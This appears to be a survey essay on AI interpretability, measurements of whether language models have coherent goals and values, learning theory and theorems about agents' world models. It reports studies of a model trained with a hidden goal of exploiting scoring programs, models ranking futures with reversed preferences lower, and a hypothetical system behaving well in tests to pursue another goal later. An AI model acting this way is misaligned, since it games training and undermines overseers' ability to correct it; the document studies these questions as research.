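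Gao's evidence is that circuits are getting simpler. In 2022 researchers explained how a language model predicts "Mary" after text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left out a large part of the network. Gao's group trained models in which most of the weights are zero, and could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

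These results show that a network can do such tasks in a simple way, but not that ordinary networks do, because Gao's group built its models to be simple. Gao thinks the techniques could be extended to existing models but accepts that this approach can't scale to the most advanced ones. Gao also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised for explanations.

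One reply to Gao argues that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems inherit much of the world's detail, which is more than any person could hold in mind. Examining only the part relevant to one question doesn't entirely solve the problem, since something elsewhere in the network could invalidate the answer. For example, when researchers switch off one component, others sometimes take over its function, which makes the first look less important than it was. A supporter of Gao's aim answered that partial methods are also limited, because if developers train a model against a warning sign they have found inside it, the model may learn to hide the sign.

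Results from 2026 give some support to each side. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found suggest that patient work can uncover order in an ordinary language model. But in January the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of alignment, published AlgZoo, a collection of networks that nobody had fully interpreted although each has fewer than 1,500 weights. Few people had tried to explain them, so short explanations may still exist, but AlgZoo does show that small size alone doesn't make a network easy to understand.

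If researchers find a shorter description that predicts a network's behaviour just as well, then at least some of the earlier complexity came from their tools. This has happened several times with arithmetic, as researchers moved from studying single neurons to studying directions and groups. But it can't happen for everything a language model knows. No rule gets from Texas to Austin, so a model that knows all fifty state capitals has to store something like a list, even if its method for looking them up is simple.

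Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the programs that score models during training. The features for those biases were active in every conversation between a user and the model, as if the goal had become part of the character the model plays. Lindsey and colleagues had expected them to be active only where the biases were relevant. The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find goals by looking inside a model, but the researchers already knew what to look for.

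Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would probably miss a dangerous mechanism, so finding nothing should be only slightly reassuring. For example, if there is a 10% chance that a model has such a mechanism, and a search would detect it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm, then a search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to 7.7%.

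## Whether language models have coherent goals and values: measurements of 2025 and 2026

Researchers can also study a model's goals through its behavior. They can ask it to choose between options, as economists do with people, or give it the same task many times and see whether it fails in the same way each time. Studies of both kinds in 2025 and 2026 reached conclusions that seem to conflict, partly because they used "coherence" to mean different things.

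### Fitting a utility function to a chatbot

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer with only "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a set of 500, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, to the answers. It assumes that how much an outcome is worth to the chooser varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

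P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Φ(0) is 50%, for example, and Φ(1) is 84%.

Suppose the average worth is 1.6 for a horse, 1 for a kayak and 0 for $10, and each has a variance of 0.5, so the square root of the sum of any two variances is 1. The chooser takes the horse over the kayak 73% of the time and the kayak over the $10 84% of the time. The formula then predicts that it will take the horse over the $10 95% of the time. If it mostly took the $10 over the horse instead, no set of averages would fit, because the horse's average would have to be higher than the kayak's, the kayak's higher than the $10's, and the $10's higher than the horse's.

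Shah's point that some utility function fits any behaviour relied on describing each action as its own outcome. In this study, the same 500 outcomes appeared in different pairs, so the choices could have contradicted one another, and a good fit is evidence that they were consistent. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and found that less than 1% formed a cycle in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

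Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility, even when they had to estimate the odds themselves. For example, the value they gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the values they gave to each possible candidate winning, weighted by their estimated odds. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

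The researchers also found some evidence of these values inside the models. They trained a simple formula to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and in larger models its estimates predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. But as with the recordings from monkeys' brains, activity that matches value does not necessarily produce the choice.

Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Such a model may deny valuing people from one country more than those from another when asked directly. People can similarly contradict themselves by choosing one bet over another but putting a higher price on the one they rejected. It isn't obvious in either case which answer reveals the real preference.

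GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later also followed a hyperbolic curve, as many people's do. One such curve divides a sum by 1 plus a tenth of the number of months until payment. On this curve, $1,300 in six months is worth $813, less than $1,000 now. But $1,300 in 30 months is worth $325, more than the $294 that $1,000 in 24 months is worth. Someone who kept applying this curve would plan to wait for the larger sum and then, two years later, take the smaller one. Hyperbolic curves fit larger models' choices better, so in this respect the larger models were more predictable but no more coherent.

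The method can also miss some kinds of incoherence. Since a model has to answer "A" or "B", a preferential gap of the kind Thornley described would look like indifference. A habit of always answering "A" would also look like indifference once the researchers averaged over both orders of the options.

The fitted function is also a list of numbers rather than a short theory of what a model values. It needs two numbers for each of the 500 outcomes, or 1,000 in total. That is much shorter than a table of all 124,750 possible pairs, but it doesn't assign a value to any outcome outside the 500.

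### Making an option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases. Someone who prefers a holiday to a bicycle, for instance, should still prefer the holiday when the hotel is nicer. They took statements from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. The versions of a statement about receiving a generator could range from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. After several checks, they kept 100 of these sets.

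Each model compared all seven versions of each ladder statement with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder statement as that statement improved. A coherent model's curve should never go down. A curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% fails the test because it falls from 50% to 48%.

On average, only 59.5% of curves passed. These are the results for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without letting them reason before answering:

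| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

More capable models were not always more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, passed 60% of the time without reasoning. Reasoning raised the score in five of the six models, most of all in the weakest, but lowered it in GLM-4.5. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that smaller models may gain coherence when developers train them to imitate larger ones, though they didn't test this.

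The failures are real contradictions, because the models chose the better version about 97% of the time when they compared two versions from the same ladder directly. So a model might prefer the fifth version to the fourth, the fourth to some other statement, and that statement to the fifth. Cycles like this were very rare in the earlier study.

A strict test also makes small inconsistencies look large. Each curve has six steps, so if every step independently had a 92% chance of not going down, only about 61% of curves would pass. Most curves did trend clearly upward, and for 95% of the ladders, a version's place on the ladder helped to predict choices. Neighbouring versions are also much more alike than three outcomes drawn from a list that includes a kayak and an asteroid impact. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Models seem to have a rough ranking that,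 much like people's, becomes unreliable when options are close.

The comparison between models is less reliable, because a flat curve also passes. A model that would always rather save a child than receive a generator, however good, is perfectly coherent, but its flat curve shows nothing about how it values generators. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score in the study but the smallest share of curves with a statistically detectable upward trend, at 58%. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had the lowest score of any chatbot, and its share was 86%. Reasoning reduced this share in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of the gain in the table may come from flatter curves.

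The ladders are also imperfect. An AI judge checked whether each step changed only the intended property, but its verdict was inconclusive for at least 91 of the 100 ladders. Scores were much lower for personal freedom than for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues attribute this to disagreements about freedom in the training text, but there were only three ladders about freedom and four about life and species.

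The improvement from reasoning is relevant to the argument that an intelligent agent would notice and resolve conflicts among its preferences. A model may do some of this while working through a single question. But it doesn't carry the result over to the next question, so any resolution is weaker than the lasting bargain that Wentworth and Lorell described.

### Bias and variance

Another way to look for coherence is to examine mistakes. An AI system that pursues the wrong goal should err in the same direction each time, whereas a confused system may err in different directions. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He had asked one group of people to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group to rank them by coherence, and the ones that seemed smarter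 also seemed less coherent.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author, tested the idea by splitting a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model says 104 half the time and 112 the other half. Its average answer is 108, so the bias is 8 and the squared bias is 64. Each answer is 4 away from the average, so the variance is 16. The squared bias and the variance add up to 80, which is also the average of the squared errors, 16 and 144.

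Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, in this case 16/80, or 20%. A second model that answers 99 or 103 has a bias of 1 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 80%. It is far more accurate than the first model, and its answers are closer together, but a larger share of its error comes from inconsistency.

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually at least 30 times per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repair, and questions designed to reveal dangerous tendencies, such as a wish to survive. For multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of the formula. They note that these were leading models in the summer of 2025. More capable models have since replaced them, so the study is more useful as an example of how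 to study the question than as evidence of how current systems fail.

Their clearest finding was that error-incoherence rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to one question about being disconnected. If a model has a stable wish to survive, that wish should show up in its answers to questions like this one.

Task difficulty could explain much of the trend, because models reason for longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

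This comparison accounts for difficulty, but the way a question is built could also explain the result. A question may have one tempting wrong answer that takes a few lines to justify and several others that take a page. Long attempts would then end in more varied mistakes, whichever model was answering. The finding would still help predict errors after long reasoning, but it would be weaker evidence about models in general.

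When the researchers allowed a model more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which is broadly in line with the gains Ajayi and colleagues found. The sharp rise appeared when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same question, which may often be a sign that it was struggling. So the finding doesn't mean that letting a model think for longer makes it less consistent.

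Averaging several attempts also helps, because it reduces variance without changing bias. In the example with answers of 104 and 112, averaging four independent attempts would cut the variance from 16 to 4 but leave the squared bias at 64. Averaging is easy for a quiz question but often impossible for an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file.

### Do larger models make more consistent mistakes?

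As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent, but error-incoherence on the hardest questions stayed the same or rose slightly. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

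The original abstract and publicity emphasised the cases in which larger models were more incoherent. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM replied that larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' in most of the experiments. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also argued that the small networks in the imitation experiment had high bias because they lacked ability, so their bias is not evidence about whether a capable system would have the wrong goal.

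Sohl-Dickstein answered that the count depends on how one weighs the experiments, since intelligence and error-incoherence rose together in two of the three kinds of evidence. But those two were the survey, which records people's impressions, and the imitation experiment. The tests of real language models give little reason to expect error-incoherence to rise with size in general. They do support the revised blog post's more modest claim that making models larger doesn't reliably make their errors more consistent.

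### What inconsistent errors say about goals

RobertM's more basic objection is that error-incoherence has little to do with whether a system has coherent goals. A model that failed once in a million attempts, each time in a different way, would have very high error-incoherence but still be extremely good at pursuing whatever goal it had. A broken model that always gave the same answer would have no error-incoherence.

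In a reply written on their behalf, the researchers accepted part of this criticism. They suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had studied, and acknowledged that other kinds of coherence also matter for alignment. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein also apologised for the blog post, calling parts of it sloppy, but defended the paper. He would still rather have a powerful model whose mistakes are inconsistent, because if it pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, it probably wouldn't pursue the same one every time.

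That inference is weakened by the fact that bias doesn't always come from a wrong goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a trick question every time has high bias without any hidden purpose, and most of the tasks in the study measured knowledge or skill. We would expect more errors of every kind as tasks get harder, so a rising share of variance need not be evidence about goals.

Variance has several causes as well. An agent may forget an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to check something it could easily have looked up, or weigh two conflicting values differently on different attempts. Only the last is instability in the agent's values. Researchers could separate these causes by repeating the instruction just before the decision, or prompting the agent to look for more information, and seeing which failures disappear.

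A system that behaves well during tests in order to pursue another goal later would be especially hard to detect this way. Sohl-Dickstein argued that it would count as biased, because it consistently brings about something people don't want. That is true of its behavior after release, but during the tests it would try to give the right answers, so its visible errors would be ordinary mistakes, which could easily be inconsistent.

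The paper also argued that we shouldn't expect AI systems to act as optimisers unless developers put in considerable effort, because almost none of the ways a complicated system could behave involve pursuing a fixed goal. RobertM replied that almost none of them involve writing grammatical English either, and language models do that well because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that developers have to work for every useful property. But he thought they work hard to reduce total error, but not to change how it divides into bias and variance, so how the error left after training divides between the two is an open question.

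One commenter on RobertM's essay gave a better reason to think the measure is relevant. If a system's abilities extend to new situations but its intended goals don't, it should fail competently, so its errors should be consistent. In a well-known example, a game-playing agent had learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Mostly inconsistent errors would then be evidence against this kind of failure. The commenter thought this study's evidence was extremely weak, which seems right, but the reasoning could support a better test.

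A badly chosen training objective is a risk even if the hot mess theory is correct. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a model's departures from the goal it was trained for and the gap between that goal and what its developers wanted. More capable models might eliminate the departures and most of the variance without narrowing the gap at all.

### What longer tasks show

Recent AI models can complete long tasks, despite the finding that reasoning for longer makes errors less consistent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was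 about an hour in March 2025 and had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026.

If a model were equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of work, a one-hour horizon would mean a 50% chance of failure per hour, and a 27-hour horizon would mean about 2.5%. At the 50% rate, the model would finish a 27-hour task about once in 134 million attempts. To finish such a task half the time, an agent has to keep to its objective through a long series of actions and usually has to notice and repair some of its own mistakes.

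The trend seems solid, although the exact horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's method to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

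Ordinary work may also be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to compare estimates based on METR's results with the length of tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Models have improved fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, because developers can train them on the outcome. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

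Longer time horizons don't contradict the measurements of error-incoherence, because a time horizon depends on how often a model fails, while error-incoherence depends on how its failures vary. Given ten tasks that would each take a person 27 hours, a model could complete five every time and never complete the other five, or it could complete each of the ten on half its attempts. Both patterns give the same time horizon, but the failures are perfectly consistent in the first and highly variable in the second.

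Another commenter on RobertM's essay pointed out that Google can do far more than it could with fewer than ten employees but is probably less well coordinated. The company's size and skill may matter more for safety than its internal disagreements. An AI system that wastes half its effort could still be dangerous if the other half were enough to achieve its goals.

METR's results are therefore good evidence that language models can pursue a task coherently, at least when success is easy to define. They are much weaker evidence that models have stable values of their own, because a model can reliably complete the tasks it is given without showing what it would choose for itself. The same model can spend a day strengthening a program's security for one user and another day looking for ways to break into it for someone else.

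To find out whether a model has values beyond its current task, researchers would need to see what stays the same when the task changes. They could give it long assignments with different aims and look for a side effect that it consistently produces or avoids, even when this makes it do the assignment less well. Choices between short statements can suggest what to look for. But in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, even the largest models often departed from their rankings when answering freely, and none of them had to act on an answer.

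Such values may also be easy to change. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on choices held back for testing. However, larger models in the same study gave lower rankings to futures where their own preferences had been reversed. The researchers found no sign that current models act on this preference. If a future model did, its ability to stick to a task for days would make its values harder to correct.

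## New mathematical theories of learning and agency, 2022 to 2026

If retraining can change a model's values, a lasting theory may have to describe training itself. Simon and colleagues see a theory emerging that they call "learning mechanics", because they expect it to describe how training changes a network's weights, much as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects.

They offer five kinds of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Other networks are easier to analyse when treated as infinitely large. Some measurements of real networks follow simple mathematical laws. Theory already helps engineers make good choices for some of the settings they fix before training. Finally, networks with different designs often behave alike. For example, image generators with quite different designs produce nearly the same picture from the same random noise.

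### A network with an exact solution

The two-weight network that illustrated back-propagation, with output y = w₂w₁x, is the smallest example of a deep linear network. Suppose the right output is sx and both weights start at the same small positive value. Let a be the product w₂w₁, which is what the network has learned so far. In training, each weight changes at a rate equal to the other weight times the remaining error, s − a. With very small steps, the product therefore follows

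da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because a is almost zero, then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s.

In 2014 Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed that larger networks of this kind, given suitable starting weights, learn each pattern in their data according to a separate copy of this equation, where s is the strength of the pattern. Suppose a strong pattern (s = 3) distinguishes plants from animals, a weak one (s = 1) distinguishes birds from fish, and a starts at 0.001 for both. By time 2 the network has learned 98% of the strong pattern but only 5% of the weak one. It reaches 96% of the weak one at about time 5. With many patterns of different strengths, the error can fall in steps, with long periods between them when little seems to happen.

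Real networks also tend to learn simpler things first. But a deep linear network can only multiply each input by a number and add the results, so it cannot learn to detect that exactly one of two switches is on. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have solved only special cases of networks without this restriction and have no general framework for such networks.

### Laws measured in real networks

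In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error of language models on new text falls smoothly as the models get larger, as long as data and computing power aren't the limit. The error is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights. A model ten times larger has 16% less error, and halving the error requires a model about 9,000 times larger. Researchers call this a scaling law, and similar laws hold for the amount of data and computation. Developers use them to decide how to divide a computing budget.

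Nobody can yet derive the exponent, 0.076 in this case, from the properties of the text and the network. Simon and colleagues compare such laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which Kepler found before anyone could explain them.

Another law already has a partial explanation. When researchers train networks on all the data at once, the curvature of the error surface typically rises to 2/η, where η is the size of each training step, and stays close to it. Near a low point, the surface is shaped roughly like a bowl. If its curvature in some direction is h, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom in that direction by 1 − ηh. With a step size of 0.01, a curvature of 50 halves the distance each time. If the curvature is above 2/η, which is 200 here, the weights overshoot the bottom by more each time. A curvature of 210, for example, multiplies the distance by −1.1. The overshooting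 doesn't ruin the training because the surface isn't a perfect bowl, and the swings push the weights towards flatter places.

The theory has practical uses too. The best step size usually shrinks as a network gets wider, and searching for it on a large model takes a lot of compute. Theorists studying infinitely wide networks worked out how to rescale the weights and steps so that the best setting stays nearly the same as width changes. Engineers can now find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

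### Is such a theory possible?

Some sceptics argue that if there were a theory of deep learning, researchers would have found it after decades of work. Simon and colleagues reply that today's large networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that other sciences also took decades to mature. These points explain why a theory could exist that nobody has found, but they aren't evidence that one does. Another objection is that language models are far more complicated than anything theorists can solve. Simon and colleagues answer that partial theories are already useful, for example in choosing step sizes.

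Others think we need a theory of data. Simon and colleagues agree that we also need one, and this may be the hardest part. They hope that networks learn mostly from a small set of statistics of their data, which would make a compact theory possible. Nobody has found such a set for human writing.

They also accept that a model's personality and goals are far from what their theory describes. They add psychology, for the study of goals, to their comparison with physics and biology, and expect to need all three.

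Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in some small or specially constructed cases. It also predicts averages, which can hide rare failures. Suppose a model's error is 2 on ordinary text but 20 on one text in ten million. The rare text raises the average error by less than two millionths, so even a very accurate scaling law might not reveal it, though it could be the text that matters most for alignment. A developer who wants to rule out disaster needs a limit on the worst case, or at least a way to identify the dangerous rare cases.

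Even in simple cases, theorists can't yet predict which goal a network will learn. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, poses this as an open problem, using a one-dimensional version of a game in which an agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, "move right" and "go to the coin" fit the data equally well. A theorem gives the answer for an agent that only adds up weighted inputs, and that answer depends on how the inputs represent positions as numbers. But nobody knows how likely each goal is for a network with just two hidden neurons.

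### How much room a solution has

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, addresses a related question: which of many equally accurate solutions will a learner find? It starts by measuring how much of the space of possible weights gives nearly the best result. If V(ε) is the volume of weight settings whose error is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

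V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a factor that changes slowly. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. When λ is small, many settings do almost equally well.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If its error is a² + b², both weights have to be close to zero for the error to be small, and λ is 1. Only 0.008% of settings have an error below 0.0001. If its error is a²b², only one weight has to be close to zero, and λ is ½. In this case, 5.6% of settings have an error below 0.0001, about 700 times as many. In general, λ is half the number of weights if the data determine every weight, and less if some can vary freely. It measures how precisely training has to set the weights, so a network with billions of weights can still be simple in this sense.

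Watanabe proved that a learner that follows Bayes' rule prefers solutions with a small λ. After n examples, it in effect gives each solution the score

nL + λ ln n

where L is the average error, and prefers the solution with the lowest score. Suppose one solution has a λ that is 10 lower than another's, but an average error that is 0.01 higher. With fewer than about 9,000 examples, the learner prefers the simpler solution, and with more it prefers the accurate one. A learner's behaviour can therefore change suddenly while its data grow steadily. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses a similar competition between solutions to explain grokking, the sudden change from memorised answers to a general method.

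If two solutions are equally accurate, the one with the smaller λ is favored. This resembles Solomonoff's preference for short programs, but researchers can estimate λ for a real network. They start from its trained weights, keep training with random noise added at each step, and measure how much the error rises on average.

However, developers usually train networks by gradient descent rather than Bayes' rule, and Levine considers it a central open question whether gradient descent has the same bias toward simple solutions. The theory also doesn't imply that the simplest solution is the one developers want. "Move right" may well have a smaller λ than "go to the coin".

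### What the learning coefficient has shown

Researchers have used λ to find stages in a network's development. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes five stages that an earlier team found in a small language model. In the first stage, the model learned which words or word fragments often follow each other. In the second, it learned longer patterns, including some with gaps. In the third, it formed components that look back at the previous word. In the fourth, it began to form induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase, for example by predicting "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier. The team could not determine what mainly changed in the fifth stage. The change might be something important that they had no other way to notice, or it might be of no interest.

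According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), a refined version of λ has also helped researchers follow how parts of a language model specialise during training. Levine reports that related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a model with a billion weights, but that the evidence is preliminary and comes mostly from small networks.

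*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) identifies obstacles to going further. Researchers usually don't know which mechanisms a large model contains, so they can't check the measurements against them. It is also unclear whether λ adds much to ordinary measurements of curvature. In the example with error a²b², curvature alone gives the right λ at most of the best settings, where the surface is flat in one direction and curved in the other. It fails only where both weights are zero, because the curvature there is zero in every direction. The new theory is needed at crossing points like this one, where λ is also hardest to calculate.

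### What a capable agent must know

The theories so far begin with training, but a theory can also begin with what an agent can do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its surroundings work.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other, and where the probability that an action leads to a given result never changes. They also assume that, given any goal of up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They don't assume that the agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms or that its developers trained it in a particular way.

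The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to find out whether the agent has learned this. The researcher gives the agent a goal it can reach in two ways: turn left and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pulls, or turn right and then have it open more than k times. The agent can't influence how often the pulls open the door, so a competent agent picks whichever result is more likely. If k is 50 it turns right, and if k is 90 it turns left. The researcher finds that it switches at about 70, and so learns the probability without looking inside the agent.

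An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues proved that if the true probability is P, the error in the researcher's estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.07. With 10,001 steps, it is at most about 0.007. So an agent that can carry out long plans must have information about its surroundings that is accurate in this sense. They also proved that this doesn't hold for agents that only pursue goals they must reach at the next step. Nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

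In an experiment, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything around them, and showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

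In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related result, that an agent must know what causes what if it is to keep succeeding when someone changes its surroundings. Levine illustrates this with a thermostat, which turns on whatever it is connected to when the temperature drops. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder.

The theorem is a good example of a clean theory of agency, because its proof idea is short and its conclusion applies to any agent that is competent in the required sense. But the world model it implies need not be short, because it includes a probability for every possible result of every action in every state. An agent that could do almost anything on Earth would need an enormously complicated model. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If an action has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident,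 the estimate of that chance, with 101 steps and the same δ, could be wrong by about five in 1,000.

### Beliefs without values

A researcher has to know an agent's goal to recover its world model. In the door example, the researcher chose the goal. Richens and colleagues point out that a goal and a world model together determine good behaviour, and that other researchers have developed methods for inferring a goal from behaviour and a world model. Their own method infers the world model from behaviour and the goal.

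If an agent's beliefs and goals are both unknown, its behaviour isn't enough to identify them. Someone carrying an umbrella on a dry day may expect rain or may just like the umbrella. Levine cites a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that the same behaviour always fits many combinations of beliefs and goals unless one makes further assumptions. This matters most when a system pursues a hidden goal while appearing to do what it is told, because a researcher would then interpret its choices using the wrong goal.

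The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows only that someone could reconstruct a world model from the agent's choices. They don't claim that the agent uses this model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, including simulators, video generators and the knowledge implicit in an agent's behaviour. The theorem covers the last of these, but it could still help with the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which requires an accurate model of an AI system's surroundings. If people can't build that model themselves, they might extract it from a capable agent.

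### Concepts that two observers share

A person might be unable to use a world model extracted from an AI system, because the system might divide up the world in an unfamiliar way. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee that one way of dividing up the world can be translated into another. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about what they will see but may explain it using different hidden quantities, or latents.

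A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once you know its value, you learn nothing more about one part of what you observe by studying another part. The second, redundancy, is that you can work out its value from any one part alone. The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Once you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about the molecules on one side of a room by studying those on the other, and you can measure the temperature on either side.

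Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, provided his also meets the mediation condition. Suppose they both watch two batches of 1,000 tosses of a biased coin. Bob's latent is the coin's exact bias, say 60% heads, while Alice's is only whether the coin lands mostly heads or mostly tails. Either batch alone is almost certain to reveal which, so her latent meets the redundancy condition. Anything the two batches have in common must come from the bias, so Bob's latent meets the mediation condition and determines Alice's. He can tell from the exact bias that the coin lands mostly heads, but she can't work out the exact bias from her latent.

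They also proved the converse. If Alice's latent meets the mediation condition but not the redundancy condition, she has no such guarantee, because Bob could use one batch of tosses as his latent, and hers might not be a function of it. The results still hold approximately when the conditions are met only approximately, which matters because few real concepts meet them exactly. If the coin's bias is very close to 50%, for example, one batch may land mostly heads and the other mostly tails.

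Not everything has a natural latent. Two sisters' heights are related because they share parents, but neither height is enough to work out exactly what the sisters have in common. Concepts such as harm or a good life might also lack a natural latent. The temperature of a gas can be measured in any part of it, but it is less obvious that what people mean by a good life can be worked out from many separate parts of the world.

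The evidence that minds converge on natural latents is indirect. Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn a word from a few examples, so they must already have nearly the right concept. They also cite neural networks that contain concepts people can recognise, and the partial convergence between different networks. These facts suggest that different minds often form similar concepts, but the cause could be something other than natural latents, such as similar brains or training on human writing. A better test would measure whether the concepts that networks share meet the two conditions for natural latents and unshared ones fail them. Even a perfect translation of an AI system's concepts into human ones would reveal its beliefs but not its goals.

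### When proof becomes cheap

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with separate computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The first version was more than 200 times as long as the second, so a long and messy explanation isn't strong evidence that no short one exists.

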